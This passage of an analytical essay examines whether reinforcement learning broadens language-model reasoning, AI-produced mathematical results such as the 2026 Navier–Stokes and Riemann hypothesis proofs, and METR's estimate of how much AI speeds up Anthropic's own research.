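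Other results are mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models. Its method uses a teacher to guide the model on problems at or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher, as in distillation. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers a model gives without changing how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the success of reinforcement learning "highly contingent" on the base model. Training mostly makes the model more reliable on problems the base model can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond the base model's reach.

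That middle position fits the evidence best. It implies that developers can't rely on RLVR alone to take a weak base model to general intelligence, and may need better base models or gradually harder problems. But greater reliability is valuable in itself, because a correct answer among 256 attempts is of little use when there is no easy way to tell which one it is.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

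In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that the written reasoning was less than it seemed. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

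Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds collapsed to zero beyond a certain difficulty. As the reasoning models neared that point, they began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test caused some of these failures. Models had to list every move, and long solutions did not fit within their output limits. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet the test marked models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 discs, models wrote it correctly. He later said he had meant the reply partly as a joke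 and that it contained mistakes.

The objection that some puzzles were impossible is sound, but it affects only one of the four kinds. Output limits explain only some of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. But the models also failed with ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens.

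A small error rate could explain much of that failure. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of getting all 1,023 moves right, and at 99 per cent it has almost none. The score can therefore collapse suddenly even if reliability declines gradually, just as abilities seemed to emerge suddenly on the ten-step tasks. A small error rate does not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder.

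Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't guarantee success here either. The number of moves grows exponentially with the number of discs, so with enough discs, a chain of thought whose length is a fixed power of the number of discs would be too short to list every move. *The Illusion of Thinking* is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by writing out each step. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where a model can write a program and run it.

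### Does the skill transfer to work that no program can check?

Skills transfer between subjects with checkable answers, though unevenly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on one of four subjects and tested them on the others. In nine of the twelve combinations, the trained model did better than the base model. Training on mathematics helped in every other subject, but training on database queries made the model slightly worse at mathematics. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used invented equations to test which reasoning strategies carry over to unfamiliar problems, and found that changing the strategies a model learns can greatly improve transfer.

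The effect of mathematical training on a model's other abilities also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved those abilities, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether training on checkable work carries over to uncheckable work. The researchers trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised questions with known answers and were rewarded by a verifier. Another practised open-ended conversation and was rewarded by a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge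 preferred each copy's answer to another model's.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

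Training on mathematics clearly made the model better at conversation, but it scored only about half as high on AlpacaEval as the model trained on conversation. Training on more questions with checkable answers didn't close the gap: an earlier model from 2025, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3. Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. The model trained only on conversation did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics.

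The transfer is real but limited, and the experiment can't show how much of what transferred was reasoning. A base model is poor at conversation partly because it has not learned to answer questions in a helpful form, and practice on any kind of question may teach it that. The model was also small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may transfer more.

Conversation is also relatively easy to train for, even though its answers can't be checked as right or wrong, because people can read two answers and immediately say which they prefer. Developers can train a reward model on those preferences and use it to train the language model. But it may take years to find out whether a research direction works, so a reward model trained on experts' first impressions would reward ideas that sound promising, which may not be the ones that work.

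Dario Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about this in a February 2026 conversation. Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. Apart from wars and other disruptions, his main doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel replied that this doubt suggested Amodei didn't believe the models generalise, since people get better both at tasks that are easy to verify and at tasks that are not. Amodei answered that he was almost sure because Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

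Yin and colleagues' results partly support both Amodei and Patel. Skill does carry over, as Amodei said, but practice on checkable tasks leaves a gap that more of the same practice does not remove, as one would expect if Patel is right. Amodei did not describe his evidence, and he runs a company that benefits if people believe his claim. But he did not claim that transfer was complete. He said that if he was wrong, models would do all the verifiable tasks and many of the others, but not all of them.

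Patel doubted that such models could automate even software engineering, which includes hard-to-check work such as writing long memos about a company's vision. Amodei replied that writing such memos is part of running the company, though he accepted that engineers do write design documents. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei. It argues that skills trained on checkable tasks often carry over to other tasks, though less well, and that more work can be checked than one might think, because many large tasks are made up of checkable parts.

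AI research has many such parts. A program can check whether code runs, whether a new training method lowers error, and whether a result replicates. But a laboratory can pass all these checks while working on the wrong problem. So even in Amodei's less hopeful case, models could take over much of the coding and testing, while people would still have to choose most of the questions.

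## Have language models produced new ideas?

A system that could only recombine known ideas might greatly speed up AI research without supplying the breakthrough that sceptics think is missing. The best way to judge whether language models are limited in this way is to look at what they have discovered. Mathematics provides the clearest evidence, because a program can check a proof line by line and people had posed the hardest problems long before the models existed.

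### Solving, linking and inventing

Solving a posed problem means answering a question that someone else asked, where everyone agrees what would count as an answer. Linking means noticing that a method or result from one field applies in another. Inventing means creating a concept or research programme that lets people ask questions they could not ask before.

Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, gave examples of linking and inventing in a conversation with Patel. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found a formula describing the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognised the formula from work on the energy levels of atomic nuclei. That link depended on two people happening to talk, and Sanderson thinks a language model trained on both fields should be able to find it on its own.

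Fermat's Last Theorem states that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The proof connected the theory of elliptic curves with the theory of modular forms, but mathematicians had to build both theories before anyone could ask how they were related. Sanderson compared building theories like these to building mountains, and he thought it was a different skill from the ones models had shown so far.

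By 2025, there were signs that language models could link ideas from different areas. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt said that GPT-5 had solved an open problem by itself, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* notes that peer review was still pending.

Johannes Kepler's career shows how far trial and error can go. The mathematician Terence Tao retells it in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*. Kepler first believed that the five Platonic solids, nested between the spheres of the six known planets, explained the sizes of the orbits. Tycho Brahe's observations showed that this theory was off by about 10 per cent. After years of work on the same data, Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses and that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Ten years later he found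 a third law,

*T*² = *k* *a*³,

where *T* is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, *a* is its average distance, and *k* is the same for every planet. Kepler could not explain the law, but Newton later could. A planet on a circular orbit of radius *r* accelerates toward the Sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². Replacing *T*² with *kr*³ gives 4π²/(*kr*²), so the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance.

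Patel suggested that Kepler worked like a language model at high temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random. Kepler tried many strange relationships, some involving musical notes, and Brahe's data showed which held. Tao agreed that Kepler had tried many ideas, but said that ideas need an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop". Brahe deserves part of the credit, because his observations were ten times as precise as any before them. On this account, a model could make a discovery like Kepler's without deep insight if it had enough ideas and good enough data to test them.

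Copernicus's idea would have been much harder to verify. His model, which put the Sun at the centre and had the planets move in circles, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. A training method that rewarded accuracy would have given Ptolemy's model the higher score. Patel argues that the better theory survived this period through judgement that nobody understands well enough to turn into a training signal. He and Sanderson also discussed how the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to become clear. Deep learning took less time, but neural networks often did worse than rival methods in the decades before 2012. If the missing framework for AI also does worse than its rivals at first, a verifier that rewards immediate results will reject it.

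### What models have solved

Models can now solve almost all hard mathematics problems with known answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems kept by the research institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. The gain is very large, but people wrote the problems and already knew the answers.

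Results on open problems are more mixed. Epoch also tested models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the models solved two in a run with a fixed budget. That 3 per cent success rate is remarkable for questions nobody had answered. The test is useful because it counts the failures, while announcements of famous results rarely mention how many other problems the same system attempted.

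In May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and OpenAI's system concluded that it can.

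IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step.

Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They disagreed more about what it had achieved. The proof concerns a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his research,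 told NPR that the paper "doesn't teach us much" in its present form, though it might after serious rewriting.

People had also largely chosen the question. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the prize problems to be solved. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The agents therefore had a precise question, and there was good reason to think it could be solved. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

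In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among that month's releases. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The claims counted therefore have very different levels of support. Alpöge's timeline of his next discovery starts with a result that OpenAI announced at the time, so at least one result proved useful to a competitor within weeks.

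### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by not much more than √*x*.

AI had already made partial progress on the Riemann Hypothesis. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved a weaker result about the zeros while trying and failing to prove the full hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions an earlier AI proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line where Riemann expected them. In the title, he mocks an old description of language models as systems that merely repeat patterns in their training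 text.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Such a proof could prove a statement other than the Riemann hypothesis, rely on a hidden assumption, or pass because of a bug in the checker. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the language and its main library of mathematics, checked for all three problems. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the library's definition of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

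Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, is old-fashioned, strictly literal software. It is therefore unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

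The communities certified the proof within a day. Alpöge's wider claim, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, also passed Sutherland's checks, though the proof does not cover every kind of L-function. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this is not evidence of an error, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

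### What did Claude contribute?

Alpöge's proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts points by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones separately. If it has a zero of multiplicity *m* at every point, then

number of points ≤ *D*/*m*,

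so a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians use derivatives to find repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, and the method did not carry over to the primes.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two ideas from a toy problem and guided the work to the right comparable setting. This led him and Claude to try a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude then suggested using √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or 1,000 links when *X* is a million. Alpöge says that there were tens of such contributions and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

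Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The comparison fits Alpöge's account of how the work began, but may give him too much credit for how it ended. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". His account is the main evidence for who did what, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

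Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Sanderson had made a similar distinction before the proof appeared. He thought that connecting known fields was the kind of mathematics language models should do well, while a solution that needed a new type of mathematics would show a new skill.

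As Alpöge describes it, the proof looks more like linking existing ideas. It joins Stepanov's argument, ideas from Fourier analysis, and the theory of theta lifts, although he calls one of the ideas in the toy problem new and shocking. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Until someone does, mathematicians can't settle whether it does more than link existing ideas. They may soon understand it, because Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, 99.6 per cent fewer than before, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

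In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a surprising move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won that game, so observers knew within hours that the move had not been a mistake. The proof assistant Lean verified the Riemann proof almost as quickly. There can be no comparable test for a new concept, because its value depends on what other people later do with it.

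These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have read, but weaker evidence that they can invent, because people had posed all the famous problems. In the August result, Claude went slightly beyond its instructions. It noticed that it had found something other than what it was asked for, offered to write it up, and recommended that a number theorist check it. That takes some judgement about what is interesting, but it is far from starting a research programme.

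It also doesn't mean much yet that no model has started a research programme. Mathematicians told NPR in September that AI had become a force in their field only in the previous six months. If it can take decades to see whether a new concept is important, nobody could know by the end of 2026 whether a model had invented an important one. Researchers could get an answer sooner by leaving a known discovery out of a model's training data and testing whether the model can make that discovery itself.

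### Discoveries about AI itself

Models have already improved some of the methods used to build AI. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model write many candidate programs, scores them automatically, keeps the best tenth, and uses those to produce the next batch. It may repeat this tens of thousands of times. Tao took part in a test of the system on 67 mathematics problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on some, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). Tao was preparing two papers based on its results, so its output also gave a person new ideas to develop.

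Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had also found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous record was 49, which comes from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method for 2 × 2 matrices twice (7 × 7). AlphaEvolve also made an important operation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the model's training time by about 1 per cent. Such gains can add up, but a person has to define how results are scored, and the system improves an existing method without changing its purpose.

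Some researchers have made larger claims. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 designs that the paper presents as advances. All were versions of linear attention, which relates tokens to one another with less computation than a transformer's standard method. People had invented linear attention years earlier, and the experiments used small models. The system searched within a known family of designs, so its results are closer to AlphaEvolve's improvements than to the invention of the transformer.

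El Louadi claimed in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that no frontier model had ever proposed, validated or deployed a new architectural paradigm that its creators had not supplied. He credits people with every major advance of 2023 to 2025, including models that can use longer contexts or look up documents before answering. The designs found by automated search do not refute him if a paradigm means a change as large as the transformer. But outsiders cannot be certain that he is right, because leading laboratories no longer publish the details of their architectures or say whether a person or a model first suggested them.

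However, the claim is weaker evidence about future models than it seems, because such changes are rare even when people do all the research. Suppose the whole field produces one every ten years on average, at random times. A system as productive as the whole field would still have about a 90 per cent chance of producing none in its first year. El Louadi also argues that people define the goal and the range of possible designs in every automated search. That is true of AlphaEvolve, but Alpöge's account suggests that a model can also propose steps its user had not thought of.

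*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on AI research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of credit for using AI models. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

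Since the agents could write and run the code, they failed at the research itself, in deciding what to test and what to conclude. They were given the question, and choosing one may be the hardest part of finding a new framework. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question in one way may judge a different answer harshly. The budget was also tiny compared with those for the mathematical results. ENTER.CO gives a reported cost of $15 million for OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, 5,000 times as much. The test is good evidence that models of mid-2026 could not reliably do such research on a small budget, but it does not show what a much larger effort would achieve.

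### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel has become much more optimistic about automated AI research. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that if AI were really close to learning as people do, the laboratories' approach of training it on verifiable outcomes would be "doomed". He put a similar objection to Amodei in February 2026. On 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann announcement, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and possibly only months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

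The mathematical results support this forecast only if AI research is similar enough to mathematics. *Understanding AI* suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, but that skill at such work may not extend far beyond abstract fields. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

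The comparison works well for the parts of AI research that a program can score, such as making an operation run faster. Thousands of agents can try different approaches to such a problem at once. AlphaEvolve has already made progress on some of these problems, and language models' record in mathematics suggests that stronger models will make much more.

However, testing an idea takes far more time and money in AI research than in mathematics. Volunteers checked 17 million lines of Lean in a day, whereas a large training run can take months. Even if each of 10,000 agents needed only one $1,000 training run to test an idea, a single round would cost $10 million, two-thirds of the reported cost of the entire Navier–Stokes effort. The results are also less conclusive than a proof, because a training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

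The comparison is weakest for the breakthrough that sceptics have in mind. Riemann left a precise statement that a computer could check 167 years later, but nobody has stated as precisely what a new framework for AI must do. Researchers could score part of the problem, for example by measuring how much a system learns from a few examples. The methods that worked in mathematics could then find a new framework that scored better from the start. But if the new framework did worse at first than the theory it would replace, as Copernicus's model did, someone would have to keep working on it despite the score, and no language model has yet shown that kind of judgement.

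## How much do language models already speed up AI research?

Even without the judgement to find a new framework, language models can speed up the rest of AI research. The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company.

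Nobody can observe how much slower research in 2026 would have been without language models, so people estimate the speedup by counting things such as lines of code or by asking researchers how much faster they work. Both methods tend to overestimate the speedup.

### Faster coding and faster research

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and the other half goes to work such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Every project needs both, in fixed proportions. If AI makes coding *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, it multiplies the researcher's output by

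1 / (½ + 1/(2*s*)).

When coding is eight times as fast, output rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if coding takes no time, output only doubles, because the other half of each project takes as long as before.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. It added that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

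Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. His simplest model is a standard one from economics, in which

research output = √(code × other work).

If the other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. This exceeds the limit of two because, in this model, code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher who can easily run ten versions of an experiment doesn't have to think as hard about which one to run.

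The amount of code is some evidence that this happens. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who completed twice as many projects would write only twice as much. An eightfold increase means that code is replacing other work, that much of the new code has little value, or both. Kwa leans toward the first explanation and estimates that coding agents increase a researcher's output about 2.5 times.

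The second explanation could lower that figure considerably. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase in code to 4.4 times, and the gain in output to 2.1 times. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same function, and that about half of the code might have very little value. He put the real increase in code closer to 2.5 times, which would make researchers only about 1.6 times as productive.

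Research also needs computing power, so progress doesn't speed up as much as the researchers do. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

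### Self-reports

The best-known evidence against trusting self-reports is a trial by METR (2025) in which open-source developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In a separate check on a few of the tasks, an AI agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

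The slowdown result is now out of date, because it covered only the tools of early 2025 and one kind of programming. By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data on how AI speeds up developers and was working on better ways to assess its effect on AI research. Randomised trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because developers must agree to do some of their work without them. But it is still important that developers in the earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

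In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey that asked people about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in value at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when the developers in the trial were slower with it. This is a reason to discount the later figures, although the two results don't directly contradict each other because the groups and questions were different.

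Developers have also used staff surveys to argue that AI is not yet speeding up research dangerously. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

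For its November report, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models had improved instead of relying on code or opinion. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

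METR interviewed about fifteen staff members and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used for training, staff numbers, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of this access at length.

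The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after / points gained per year before.

Anthropic had made an estimated 1.9 years of progress, at the old rate, in one year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

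| Data or method | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The ratio depends on the earlier rate as much as on the recent one. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, and the true earlier rate was 13 points, the same recent rate gives a ratio of about 1.5. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found a lower ratio, 1.4, when it included every developer's models, and that METR offered underrated older Anthropic models as one explanation. Its other explanation was that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than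 its competitors do.

A third possibility, which Naam raises in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can adopt methods others have already shown to work, so it may improve quickly even if the frontier isn't advancing any faster.

The index could also mislead in either direction. It mostly covers well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, and progress on those may be faster than on messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. However, the index measures past progress, so it could understate the current pace if automation has recently begun to speed up research further.

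### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be advancing at 1.2 times its old pace. The research speed-up from AI would be 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the pace rose to only 1.3 times its old level, and about 2.1 if it tripled. The true figures might be slightly higher, since Anthropic's researchers were already getting some AI help before October 2025.

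METR had Anthropic's records of training compute and was confident that increases in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Training compute had been growing for years and was already contributing to the earlier rate of progress, so it could explain a faster rate only if its growth had sped up.

That leaves other inputs, such as staff, data, and the chips that researchers use for smaller experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Companies had more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. METR agreed that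 causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thought that AI's contribution had grown since then. METR's figure of 80 per cent is a judgement, and it is the weakest part of the estimate.

Anthropic's staff believed the contribution was much larger. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who worked 12 times as fast would speed up progress nearly fourfold, well above the range METR considered likely.

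Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

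Anthropic's automation index is consistent with this. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's models made these ratings and may have the same blind spots as Claude. Even if the figure is accurate and that work used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time, doing it instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The rest of a 1.7-fold speed-up would have to come from help with tasks that people still lead.

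Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first quarter of the tasks. Companies have probably automated the easier tasks first, so the index could rise more slowly later even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

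### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can therefore see how METR got 1.9 from the index, but they can't properly check why it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements.

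McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Naam thinks such secrecy is irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress, and points out that OpenAI has published more detailed data.

An earlier case shows how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.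 It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

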